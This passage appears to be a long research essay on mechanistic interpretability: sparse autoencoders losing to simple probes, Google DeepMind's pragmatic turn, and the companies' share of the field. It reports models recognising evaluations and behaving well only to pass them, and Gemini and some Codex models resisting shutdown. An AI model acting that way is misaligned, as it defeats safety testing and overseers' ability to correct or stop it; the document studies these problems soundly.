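| All the activity at one layer | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| An autoencoder's reconstruction of that activity | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |
| About 20 features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse |
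| One feature | Didn't fit even the training data | Worse, though the best came close in some cases |

Contrary to the team's prediction, the simple probe was almost perfect everywhere, and the sparse probes did worst where they should have had an advantage.

The reconstruction row helps to explain why. Write $x$ for the model's activity, $\hat{x}$ for the autoencoder's version of it and $w$ for the weights of a probe. Then

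$$w\cdot\hat{x}=w\cdot x-w\cdot(x-\hat{x}).$$

The last term is what the probe would have added to its score from the part of the activity that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. If that part were only noise, a probe trained on $\hat{x}$ should do about as well as one trained on $x$. It did almost as well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoder lost information about harmful intent. If the 0.048 is on the AUROC scale, the probe would put about one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 for the ordinary probe.

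The researchers had trained the Gemma Scope autoencoders for chat models on general text formatted as user prompts, not on real conversations. To give the autoencoders a fair chance, they trained them further on conversations, which closed about half the gap.

The ordinary probe won the comparison, but it benefited from the autoencoder. While inspecting the autoencoder features that best separated the two sets of training prompts, the team noticed one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so the team cleaned up this difference and others like it before the final test. Without the autoencoder, the ordinary probe might have learned to classify any prompt without a question mark as harmful.

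Readers also objected that the test was more fundamentally unfair, because the ordinary probe had thousands of labelled examples of the target concept, while the autoencoder had to find concepts without labels. Its features may correspond to whatever the model uses, which needn't match a human idea of harmful intent. The objection is a good one, and the team had already conceded part of it, writing in its report that it was no longer sure even a perfect autoencoder should outperform the probe. Perhaps harmful intent can't be built from a few simple concepts, or perhaps it can and the autoencoders learned those concepts badly. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that the simpler probe is the better tool for detecting harmful intent today.

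### How the team got from one result to a decision

Smith and colleagues called the result disheartening but said it wouldn't have changed their plans by itself. They also pointed to poor results elsewhere when researchers tried to use autoencoders to make models forget things or to steer their behaviour. Apollo Research had found that ordinary probes beat autoencoder-based ones at detecting deceptive behaviour. Anthropic's researchers, however, had found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting biology-related misuse, where collecting evidence from the whole prompt helped.

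*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) made the broadest comparison and found that autoencoder probes rarely beat other methods across many datasets. Autoencoders did seem useful for finding flaws in data, but simpler methods found similar flaws. Smith and colleagues describe this project as parallel work, but two of its five authors, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, were on the DeepMind team. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the project's researchers write that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Promising results had fooled them several times, and each time the advantage disappeared when they compared it with a strong enough alternative.

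The Google DeepMind team decided to pause fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. It thought the field had probably put too much effort into them, though it kept them for exploratory work. It planned to study what changes inside a model during training, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason in writing before they answer. It also continued its work on public tools, and announced Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025.

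### The pragmatic vision

By then the team had extended a decision about one tool into a general approach to research. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the start of that month, explains that the team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering and turned to problems it considered critical to making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well.

It gave two main reasons. First, models had become much more interesting to study. Before 2025, researchers had speculated about models that behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, but had seen almost no examples. Second, the old programme had made disappointing progress. When the team enlarged an autoencoder, it found new concepts that the smaller one had missed, and there was no sign that further enlargement would stop revealing more. Experiments that removed one part of a network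 could mislead, because other parts compensated. A model that reasons at length, uses tools and picks each word partly by chance is also much harder to reverse-engineer than one that makes a single prediction.

The new approach starts with a "North Star", a goal that matters for safety but that nobody can test yet, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they are being evaluated. The researchers then choose a proxy task that they can measure on a current model and that should show progress towards the goal. They try simple methods first and build complicated ones only if those fail.

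Their main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team, which had five people, took a pair of prompts, one telling the model it was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. They recorded the model's activity for each, subtracted one from the other to get a direction $v$, and then subtracted some amount of that direction while the model ran:

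$$v=a_{\text{test}}-a_{\text{real}},\qquad a'=a-\alpha v.$$

For example, if two neurons have activations of (3, 1) on the test prompt and (1, 1) on the other, $v$ is (2, 0). The change lowers the first neuron's activation by an amount set by $\alpha$ and leaves the second's unchanged. When this made the model less suspicious, misaligned behaviour appeared in roughly 8% of cases. Many people had expected sparse autoencoders to find cleaner directions for such concepts, but they did no better than this subtraction.

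The case is persuasive because the researchers repaired a test that had stopped working, on a model about to go to customers, without understanding most of what the model was doing. But Google DeepMind's team points out that the direction might itself contain some misalignment, in which case the researchers would have caused the bad behaviour they thought they were uncovering. The team doubts this but says researchers have to check.

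Proxy tasks don't have to look like safety products. In one project the team supervised, two researchers were using sparse autoencoders to study why models make things up. They unexpectedly found features that seemed to show whether the person or thing in a question was familiar to the model. To test this, they turned the features up or down, and the model began to give made-up answers about unfamiliar subjects or to answer "I don't know" about familiar ones. The team accepts curiosity as a starting point, but it recommends setting a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and dropping the idea if no measurable test has emerged by then.

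The Google DeepMind team admits that one successful project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for a proxy task at the start. Researchers working with Lindsey spent a month or two on the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a chatbot is. They eventually found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent it, which suggested ways to make the model harder to manipulate. The Google DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's group can explore more freely because it has good judgement and gets to study new frontier models before almost anyone else, so it is likely to find something. Outsiders don't have that early access, so by this reasoning they should limit open-ended exploration more than researchers at the companies do. That conclusion is odd for anyone who looks to universities for slow, basic research.

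### The case for carrying on

Leo Gao of OpenAI replied within days with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he presented as his personal opinion. He compared full understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer see many wrong assumptions at once. Without one, the programmer adds a line to print out a value, runs the program, guesses again, and may be misled for hours. Gao also expects AGI to look very different from today's models. A fix that works for reasons nobody understands may stop working without warning, and knowing why it works gives people a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

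Gao disputes the idea that ambitious work has no way to measure progress. Researchers can replace a feature's real activity with activity predicted from its description, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit, and see whether the model gets worse. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests. Gao takes this as proof that the field has plenty of room to improve, not as a reason to stop. The circuit for filling in "Mary" in GPT-2 Small involved more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. OpenAI's sparse models handle behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer work because OpenAI trained those models specially to be easy to read. Gao acknowledges this, and guesses that researchers can extend the methods to existing models.

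David Bau, who runs his own research lab, made a different case in *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) at an interpretability workshop that December. He compared pragmatic interpretability to making spectacles, which Venetian glassmakers did superbly around 1600. Galileo used the same glass to make a telescope. Venetian senators valued the telescope for spotting ships, but Galileo pointed it at the sky and found moons around Jupiter. Bau thinks AI gives people their first chance to take apart a second kind of intelligence and ask what thinking is, whether or not the answer is useful. A reader objected that Galileo had looked at the sky because he was working on the great scientific questions of his day. Bau agreed and revised the text, which brings him a little closer to Nanda's view that curiosity needs some direction.

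*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes judging interpretability research by its usefulness. It argues that researchers who do the extra work of studying a model's internals then have to compete with people who don't. The work that wins this comparison survives, whether or not it explains anything. Understanding and usefulness are supposed to be judged separately, but in practice usefulness replaces understanding as the standard.

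Nanda's team had answered some of this in advance. It agreed that the biggest discoveries may come from undirected exploration and said part of the field should pursue them. But it thought the next researcher to join would do more good on practical problems, because most researchers already prefer the intellectually satisfying ones. The team also said it would welcome a complicated method from ambitious research if the method was shown to work on a real task. In response to the charge of giving up, it said it was giving up on complete reverse engineering, in a strictly technical sense, but not on safety.

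That doesn't fully answer Gao or the critic. If the benefits of full understanding come only near the end, methods based on partial understanding will keep doing worse than simple probes until then. Tests on today's tasks would give the same results if the research were failing. But Gao can't show that full understanding is achievable, and he says it may not be.

### What happened in 2026

In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, had left with several colleagues to start a company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had been chief technology officer, took over daily operations and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*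 (2026), three unnamed engineers said that power was moving from London, where Nanda is based, to Google's headquarters in California.

None of this reporting concerns interpretability. Nanda was still leading that work at Google DeepMind in October, when Cammarata published his claim that neural networks are much easier to read than people thought. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative sides) in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, have one main function. In 2023 he had made sense of only 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL, and he now puts that figure at about 70% of a random sample of 500. Zvi warns against comparing the 1.7% and 90% figures directly.

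If Cammarata is right, one of the team's reasons for giving up on reverse engineering looks weaker. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and thought it defined a single meaning too loosely. He also doubts that readable neurons would give anyone a guarantee. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he worries that a neuron for pointed objects, firing together with one for socks, might be part of a plan to take over the world. He had already expressed this doubt to Wiblin, who reported that Nanda saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

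The team's practical programme relies heavily on probes. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well simple probes worked and suggested using them to monitor frontier models for unsafe behaviour. A probe needs very little computing power beyond what the model already uses, so a company can run one on many conversations.

### Results or managers

The team itself asked whether it was saying all this to prove its usefulness to Google. It answered no, and said it had a lot of autonomy to pursue long-term impact as it saw fit. It also pointed out that people outside the AI companies, including Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, had been making similar arguments.

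The timing supports the team's account. Its doubts grew in mid-2024 after months of unrewarding work, it then ran the experiments, and the general change of direction came after that. The company's leadership upheaval came eight months too late to explain the change. Outsiders can also repeat most of the central experiment, because the model, the autoencoders and most of the prompts are public, though one set of chat data is internal to Google.

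Gao's position is further evidence that where people work doesn't reliably predict which side they take. He defends full reverse engineering even though he works for a company under at least as much commercial pressure as Google.

But the experiments show only that sparse autoencoders lose to simpler tools at certain useful tasks. They can't show that usefulness on present-day tasks is the right standard, and the team had adopted that standard before it had the results. Google's preferences could have influenced that choice without anybody giving an order. The team's index of updates lists a recruitment notice for applied interpretability just ahead of the negative results, so the company was probably already willing to pay for practical work. The researchers also say they consider their access to Google's models, training data and computing power when they choose projects. And they thank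 Rohin Shah, a senior safety researcher at the company, for having been right about many of these points well before they were. He may have done no more than make good arguments as a colleague, but outsiders can't reconstruct those conversations. They also can't see how Google divides computing power among its teams, what it rewards with promotion, or which proposals researchers chose not to write.

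Some of the team's work does suggest independence. It searched the transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro's training for strange behaviour and reported that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested and sometimes seemed frustrated, writing in one case that its trust in reality was fading. A team set up to please product managers probably wouldn't have looked for this. But the project depended completely on Google, because outsiders don't have those transcripts. The team lacks similar access to other companies' models. After it explained why Gemini resisted being shut down, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still resisted even with the clearer instructions. Nanda's team could only guess why, because it couldn't examine the models' internals.

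The most likely explanation is that the results changed the researchers' minds and Google had no reason to object. This suggests the decision was honest, but it doesn't show how much freedom the team has, because its conclusions happened to suit Google. That freedom would face a harder test if new evidence favored reverse engineering and the team asked to spend several years on this slow work with no product in sight. Cammarata's results might have prompted such a request, but they didn't convince Nanda.

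## How much of the field the three companies hold

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's teams gave up on complete reverse engineering, and the loss to the field depended on their share of it. Nobody keeps a register of interpretability researchers or their papers, so every estimate of that share depends on who is counted. The three companies probably employ a smaller share of the field than they did in early 2024, and they lead a small minority of conference papers on AI safety. They account for a far larger share of the field's best-known tools, and their researchers still set many of the questions that others debate.

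### People

In April 2024 Chris Olah and four colleagues at Anthropic estimated in *Circuits Updates* that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, 17 of them (34%) on their own team. Seven people signed Google DeepMind's research notes the same month. If all seven worked on the subject full time, the two companies had 24 of the estimated 50 positions, nearly half, not counting anyone at OpenAI.

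The estimate comes from people who knew the field well, but it is a guess in a recruitment notice. Anthropic had 21% of the positions if the true total was 80, and 43% if it was 40. A count of jobs also tends to leave out students who work on circuits, and it may leave out the older community of language researchers that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe.

The field is so small that one employer's hiring matters a great deal. Anthropic's team hired 10 people in 2023, and a few months later it thought the whole field had about 50 positions.

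The field has since grown quickly. Robert Wiblin, introducing his 2025 interview with Neel Nanda for 80,000 Hours, said it had grown in five years from probably a handful of people to potentially hundreds. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the next such workshop, reports that more than 600 people came to the 2025 one at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Many of them were presumably students, or people from other fields who were already at the conference. But to keep a 34% share of even 300 researchers, Anthropic would have needed an interpretability team of about 100, more than five times the 18 people it had in June 2024. That is possible, but it would have been very fast growth.

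A September 2025 tally of AI safety organisations lists ten organisations and research groups under interpretability, with 122 full-time staff between them. Anthropic has 40 of those staff, or 33%, which matches its April 2024 share only by coincidence. The tally gives each organisation a single subject, so it counts everybody in Anthropic's row as an interpretability researcher and nobody in Google DeepMind's or OpenAI's. The staff numbers are rough estimates, and the tally omits university groups that don't describe their work as AI safety.

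The tally is more useful for showing changes outside the three companies. Goodfire and Transluce, both founded in 2024, had 44 people between them, slightly more than the number listed for Anthropic.

### One author list, counted

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the January 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, lists an affiliation for each of its 29 authors, which allows a different kind of count.

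| Affiliation | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 7% |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0% |
| Apollo Research | 6 | 21% |
| Universities | 9 | 31% |
| Other non-profits, start-ups and independent groups | 9 | 31% |

Five of the 29 authors, or 17%, are listed under the three companies, but the share depends on how two people are classified. Jeff Wu did his part of the work before he joined Anthropic, and leaving him out lowers the share to 14%. William Saunders is listed under METR but had managed interpretability research at OpenAI until the year before. Counting both him and Wu raises the share to 21%. Counting institutions instead of people gives two out of 19, or 11%.

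A sample of 29 is also very small. If somebody had drawn these names at random from the whole field, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 35%. The top of that range is close to the share Anthropic's team claimed for itself alone nine months earlier, so the two figures aren't clearly inconsistent.

The review's authors are also not a random sample of the field. Apollo Research compiled the review for Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, as a synthesis of its authors' views, which is why Apollo has more authors than any other organisation. Without Apollo's six, the companies' share rises to 22%. Compilers of such a review also have a reason to invite a wide range of institutions, which makes a university group of two as likely to appear as a company team of 20. OpenAI has no authors on the review, although it had published a study of GPT-4's features the previous June.

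In other author lists, the three companies' share ranges from 4% for the survey by Barez and colleagues to 100% for the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. An author list mostly reflects who organised the work.

Counting authors can also exaggerate the size of a company's team. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic's first paper on sparse autoencoders, lists 24 authors, all at Anthropic. Six months later, after a year of heavy hiring, the interpretability team had 17 members, so several authors must have belonged to other teams or left in the meantime.

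### Papers

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on the safe development of AI. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. Of the 80 papers they found from January 2022 to July 2024, 19 (24%) were about mechanistic interpretability. Only research on improving human feedback had more, with 31.

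The 24% is interpretability's share of the companies' safety papers, not the companies' share of all interpretability papers. Calculating the latter would mean dividing their 19 papers by the total number of interpretability papers published in the same 31 months, and that total is hard to find. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" in *Web of Science*, a large database of academic publications, returned 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. Dividing 19 by the sum of those gives a meaningless 54%, because the database holds few of the preprints and company reports in which this field publishes, and the search finds only work that uses that exact phrase.

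The count of 19 is also too low. A commenter on the forum version of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* listed interpretability papers missing from the count. Oscar Delaney replied that both searches had missed most of them because their titles lacked the keywords and the company's website didn't link to them. He left them out because adding papers that one reader happened to know about would have made the comparison between companies inconsistent. The count also excluded Google Brain's work from before its merger with DeepMind in April 2023, and anything a company had shared in a form other than a paper.

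That last exclusion matters more for interpretability than for most subjects, because it leaves out the informal notes that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's teams publish. Secrecy is probably a smaller problem for interpretability research, though. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies can publish it fairly safely, whereas publishing some research on resisting attacks would help attackers.

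Conference papers provide a better total for measuring the companies' share. By one classification, the three main machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 2,328 papers on AI safety between 2019 and mid-2026. Interpretability was the largest subject, with 657 papers. Affiliation counts are available only for the safety papers as a whole, not for interpretability alone. Google DeepMind appears on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together, the companies appear on at most 232 papers, or about 10%, and on fewer if any paper had authors from more than one of them.

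The share of safety papers involving the wider group of organisations and funders that specialise in AI safety has fallen. They had a part in 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019, but only 150 of the 954 (16%) from the first two conferences of 2026. Their output grew every year, but that of people with no visible connection to them grew much faster.

A language model sorted the papers using their titles and abstracts, and the search for affiliations missed some. A larger problem is that a count of conference papers leaves out Anthropic's best-known work. *Towards Monosemanticity* and the circuit-tracing study appeared on the team's own website, so neither is counted, though a student's conference paper making a minor improvement on them would be.

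### Tools

Nobody seems to have measured which interpretability tools people use most, but citations give some idea. Sparse autoencoders are the easiest case to follow because they come in several competing designs.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a University of Luxembourg survey of 138 studies, describes seven designs that replace or refine the simple penalty on having many features active. Researchers at Google DeepMind led the work on the first two (gated and JumpReLU autoencoders), and Leo Gao of OpenAI led the third (TopK). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind co-wrote the paper on the fourth, BatchTopK. The other three are more recent and have other authors. The companies therefore contributed to four of the seven designs, a far larger share than they have of papers.

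People who adopt a design also adopt its assumptions. The TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero. In one artificial test, researchers planted 128 known features in their data. TopK recovered 98.4% of them when it was allowed 20 features at a time, but 23.4% when it was allowed 50. Someone who copies this number from a company's paper may get a setting that suited the company's model but doesn't suit their own.

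Anthropic has published detailed settings for training its autoencoders. Its April 2024 notes give a learning rate, a batch size, a number of training steps and a value of 5 for $\lambda$, the weight of the sparsity penalty. The team wrote that it had chosen one starting value "in an unprincipled way". Published settings like these save other researchers weeks of trial and error, and also give them a reason to use the same kind of autoencoder as Anthropic.

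Trained autoencoders are even more convenient than recipes for training them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites both of Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collections, and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (November 2026) cites the first. Google DeepMind's team had lost much of its enthusiasm for the method by then, but its autoencoders were still part of other people's research.

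People outside the three companies also build tools. A participant in the training programme MATS co-founded Decode Research, which builds them, and Neuronpedia, a platform for research on sparse autoencoders, was announced in March 2024. Academics and non-profits have also written many of the tests that researchers use to judge autoencoders. Still, in the past three years, the trained autoencoders and settings that a newcomer is likely to start with have often come from one of the three companies.

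### Training

Nanda, who works full-time at Google DeepMind, has trained roughly 50 people through MATS. In April 2024, Anthropic estimated that about the same number of people held full-time positions in the whole field. A fair proportion of the field's younger researchers therefore learned their research habits from him.

Most of the 50 researchers trained by Nanda, who works at Google, don't seem to have ended up at the largest companies. When Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025, seven were working at major AI companies, a group that may include others besides OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. There is no public list of where the other 43 went. Some had probably finished only recently and may have joined a major company since.

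The pattern is similar for conference papers. MATS led 48 of the safety papers and Google DeepMind led 42. But Google DeepMind had some part in 107, so its researchers contributed to about 65 that another organisation led. Supervising and co-writing papers extend a company's influence well beyond its own staff, and they would be among the first activities to stop if the company told its researchers to concentrate on internal work.

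Some work from Anthropic's Fellows Program appears in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. In a 2026 project, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson worked on sparse autoencoders that average a model's activity over a whole turn of a conversation. Anthropic's researchers typically find a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly, then look for the features that were active, such as distress or awareness of being tested. Nick Turner, who co-wrote the 2023 autoencoder paper, edited the fellows' report. Fellows get close supervision and a problem that matters in practice, and they learn to do interpretability as Anthropic does it.

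Companies also hire people from universities before they have finished training. Nanda told Wiblin that he had persuaded Josh Engels to leave a PhD in interpretability a few years early and join his team. Engels had already co-written the broad comparison that found little advantage in autoencoder probes. Nanda admitted that he was biased but thought it was the right decision, because a PhD is a place to gain skills and a student who gets a good enough job has gained them.

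He also said this is a concern because the field needs people who can come up with new research agendas, and a PhD is often a better place to learn that than a company. PhD supervisors mostly let students work on whatever they like, while managers in industry allow less freedom. If companies hire the best students early, the field may gain productive researchers but lose some of the people who would have started new agendas.

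### Whether others follow

Sparse autoencoders are a good test of the companies' influence because the companies' moves can be dated. Anthropic published its first results with the method on 4 October 2023, and Google DeepMind's team announced in March 2025 that it was pulling back from it. If outside researchers follow the companies, work on the method should have risen sharply after the first date and fallen, or at least stopped growing, after the second.

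Interest in sparse autoencoders rose after Anthropic's paper, but that doesn't show that the paper caused the rise. Wiblin describes them as the field's biggest bet, and in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga recalls that researchers were very excited about them in 2023 and especially in 2024.

One problem is that everything in the field was growing. Safety papers at the three conferences went from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024. A method with 10 papers in the first year would have had about 37 in the second without becoming any more popular. What matters is the method's share,

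$$s_t=\frac{a_t}{n_t},$$

where $a_t$ is the number of papers about sparse autoencoders in period $t$ and $n_t$ is the number about interpretability of any kind. If $a_t$ goes from 10 to 37 while $n_t$ goes from 100 to 370, the share stays at 10%, and nobody has followed anybody.

A jump in the share wouldn't show that Anthropic caused it either, because other groups were working on similar methods. Lamsiyah and colleagues mention a related use of sparse codes for sentences in 2018. The references in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) include a 2022 forum post in which Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed sparse autoencoders as a way to take features out of superposition. They also include results from language models that Hoagy Cunningham and four co-authors posted in September 2023. Cunningham's paper came out no more than five weeks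 before Anthropic's, so a monthly count of papers couldn't separate the effects of the two. Both groups may simply have seen that the method was ready to try.

Anthropic may have helped to prompt the work outside the company, since the 2022 forum post was about superposition, which Anthropic's team had studied in toy models the same year. By April 2024 Cunningham was helping to write Anthropic's own research notes, so counting authors by their current employer would then have credited Anthropic with the work that is the best evidence of independent discovery.

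Later work is better evidence of the two papers' influence than the order of publication. Cunningham's paper came out first, but Nanda chose to replicate Anthropic's, posting an open-source replication and commentary nineteen days after it appeared. *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, an index of forum posts, lists his post under a title that names Anthropic. Two announcements of tools for the method, Neuronpedia and SAE-VIS, followed within six months, and Saphra and Wiegreffe's 11 follow-up papers and posts belong to the same period. Anthropic made the method popular without having invented it, helped by a well-known team, a paper with 24 authors and a website where readers could browse the features themselves.

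Anthropic's team has sometimes suggested research questions to outsiders. In the April 2024 notes, Olah and three colleagues proposed training autoencoders to limit how many features affect the model's output, as well as how many are active. They expected to be busy with other work for some months and suggested that someone else might like to try it. The same notes recommended work by other groups, including a method for finding circuits of features that researchers at MIT and Northeastern University had helped to develop on a small open model. So outsiders can get the company's attention too, though Anthropic's recommendations reach many more readers than theirs.

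Google DeepMind's retreat in March 2025 had a weaker effect. More than 20 of the works that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss carry a 2026 date, and researchers were still publishing new studies of the method that November. Some of those dates are misleading. One paper that the survey dates to 2026, on whether autoencoders find apparently meaningful features even in untrained networks, was public in January 2025, two months before Google DeepMind's announcement. Projects already under way would also have taken a while to finish. But if the field had followed Google DeepMind, it would be unlikely to have produced this much new work more than a year later.

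Some people did leave. In his post about the bubble, the author complains that researchers had begun to say the method didn't work and to imply that he should work on something else. He considered this an overcorrection. Those who stayed took up many of the doubts that Google DeepMind's team had raised. Lamsiyah and colleagues spend much of their survey on whether autoencoders beat simpler methods. In one benchmark they cite, which tests whether researchers can control the language a model answers in, adding a direction computed from the model's ordinary activity scored 84.5, while using autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

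This looks more like researchers responding to evidence than following a company, since the results were public and researchers drew different conclusions from them. The rise in 2023 and 2024 looks more like following, because there was a great deal of excitement but little evidence yet that the method was useful.

Counting affiliations misses the influence companies have through funding, because a university paper that a company paid for is counted as independent work. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) looks at which papers in AI research in general acknowledged industry funding, whereas most earlier studies had measured a company's influence by its share of authors. The papers that acknowledged industry funding had more impact and were more insular in what they cited.

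No company controlled the mechanistic interpretability workshop at NeurIPS. The organisers that NeurIPS (2025) lists include Nanda as well as Sarah Wiegreffe, one of the newer community's critics, and Martin Wattenberg of Harvard. But attendees at the next workshop, at ICML in 2026, spent the day on a question that two company researchers had raised. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the programme around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches, after Nanda's team and Gao had set out the two sides the previous December. Attendees could still reject both positions.

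## What could continue if a company withdrew

If Anthropic disbanded its interpretability team but kept training and selling Claude, the team's research on the internals of closed Claude models would stop immediately, and nobody outside the company could resume it without Anthropic's permission. Most of the other losses would come more slowly.

Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic already uses probes to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. Those probes could keep running after the team had gone. But a probe reads the internal activity of one model, so somebody has to check it, and probably retrain it, for the next one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in April, according to the model table from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. At that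 pace, the team's probes would be out of date within months unless another team took them over.

The table sorts the effects by how soon outsiders would notice them. The timings are rough judgements.

| | Stops at once | Fades within about a year | Continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | The team's work inside closed Claude models | The relevance of its findings, as new models replace the ones it studied | Work on open-weight models that people already have |
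| Computing power | The team's use of Anthropic's chips | Outside projects that relied on those chips | University clusters and public research computing |
| Tools | New releases and bug fixes | Software that nobody updates | Published methods, and code that people have copied |
| Money | Anthropic's spending on new interpretability research | Collaborations that have no other funder | Public grants and other companies' investment |
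| Jobs | Hiring and supervision | Research by people who don't find another post in the field | Research by people who do |

### Four months behind, or ten

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that, on an index combining many benchmarks, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In 2021 Olah estimated that researchers who relied on other people's models would be one to three years behind.

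The two figures cover different delays, so outsiders may have caught up less than they seem to have. Olah's includes the time researchers need to get a large model running, while Epoch AI's four months end when somebody releases an open model that scores equally well. If a university group then needs six months to get that model running and train a sparse autoencoder for it, the group is ten months behind.

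The four-month figure may also be too low. *How far behind are open models* measures how long open models take to match closed models' scores on 17 benchmarks. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several score thresholds in September 2024, and the open-weight DeepSeek R1 passed them 4.3 months later. Open models were recently 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. The gap may be smaller on public benchmarks because the open models' developers had trained them, deliberately or not, on material resembling the tests.

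The private figure may overstate the gap, because some of the "private" questions may have reached the developers of closed models, and the outside firms that host open models for testing sometimes run them badly. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that open models are 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities, and the newsletter Interconnects describes a gap of roughly 3 to 7 months on Epoch AI's own index since DeepSeek R1. Four months is therefore near the low end of the estimates, though even ten months is less than the shortest delay Olah expected for academics.

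Many interpretability researchers don't use the best open models anyway. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) looked at 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open model each one studied. Among papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. Much better open models were available by then. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering and computing costs were part of the reason.

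That survey is two years old, and some groups now work on far larger models. In February 2026, Goodfire published a guide to collecting internal activity from a model with a trillion parameters. But outsiders who use small, old models because they are cheap and familiar won't gain much from a shorter gap at the frontier.

### The same answer for different reasons

An open model that scores as well as Claude is still a different model, so if Anthropic's interpretability team closed, outsiders would have to study the open one and hope that their findings applied to Claude too.

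Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study by researchers at Meta, tested part of that hope on 11 models, some of them closed. They used tasks with a fixed set of answers, including yes-or-no questions about a passage of text. Some companies let customers see the probability a model gives to each likely answer, and from this the researchers calculated

$$\ell=\log P(\text{yes})-\log P(\text{no}).$$

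They then deleted one sentence of the prompt, recalculated $\ell$, and used the difference, $\Delta\ell$, to measure how much that sentence had mattered.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, so that $\ell$ is about 1.39. If deleting a sentence brings both probabilities to 0.5, $\ell$ falls to zero, so the sentence accounted for the model's whole preference for "yes". A second model might also start at 0.8 but stay there after the deletion, which would mean its preference didn't depend on that sentence.

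This was common. On the yes-or-no questions, for a typical pair of one open and one closed model, the open model's values of $\ell$ accounted for 67% of the variation in the closed model's values. For $\Delta\ell$, the figure was 40%. An outsider could therefore use an open model to predict a closed model's answers much better than they could predict the reasons for those answers.

Studying the open model's internals didn't solve the problem. The researchers looked at attention patterns, which show which parts of the text a model draws on. These were very similar across open models, with a typical similarity of 90%, but they predicted almost nothing about which sentences affected a closed model's answer. Finding the same pattern in five open models might be a good reason to expect it in GPT-4o, but it wouldn't show what GPT-4o's answer depended on.

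The two models' answers match partly because both are correct. When Chlenski and colleagues counted only questions that both models had answered correctly, agreement was higher on the sentences than on confidence. The tests also used short tasks and models that are now well behind the frontier, and deleting a sentence doesn't reveal a mechanism. Two models could contain the same circuits but use them to different degrees. So the result doesn't refute Olah's idea that different networks learn the same features, but it means researchers should check that an explanation of one model holds for another before applying it.

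They can't make even this check on some of the most important models. The researchers had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because customers can't see any probabilities from either.

### Companies decide what is open

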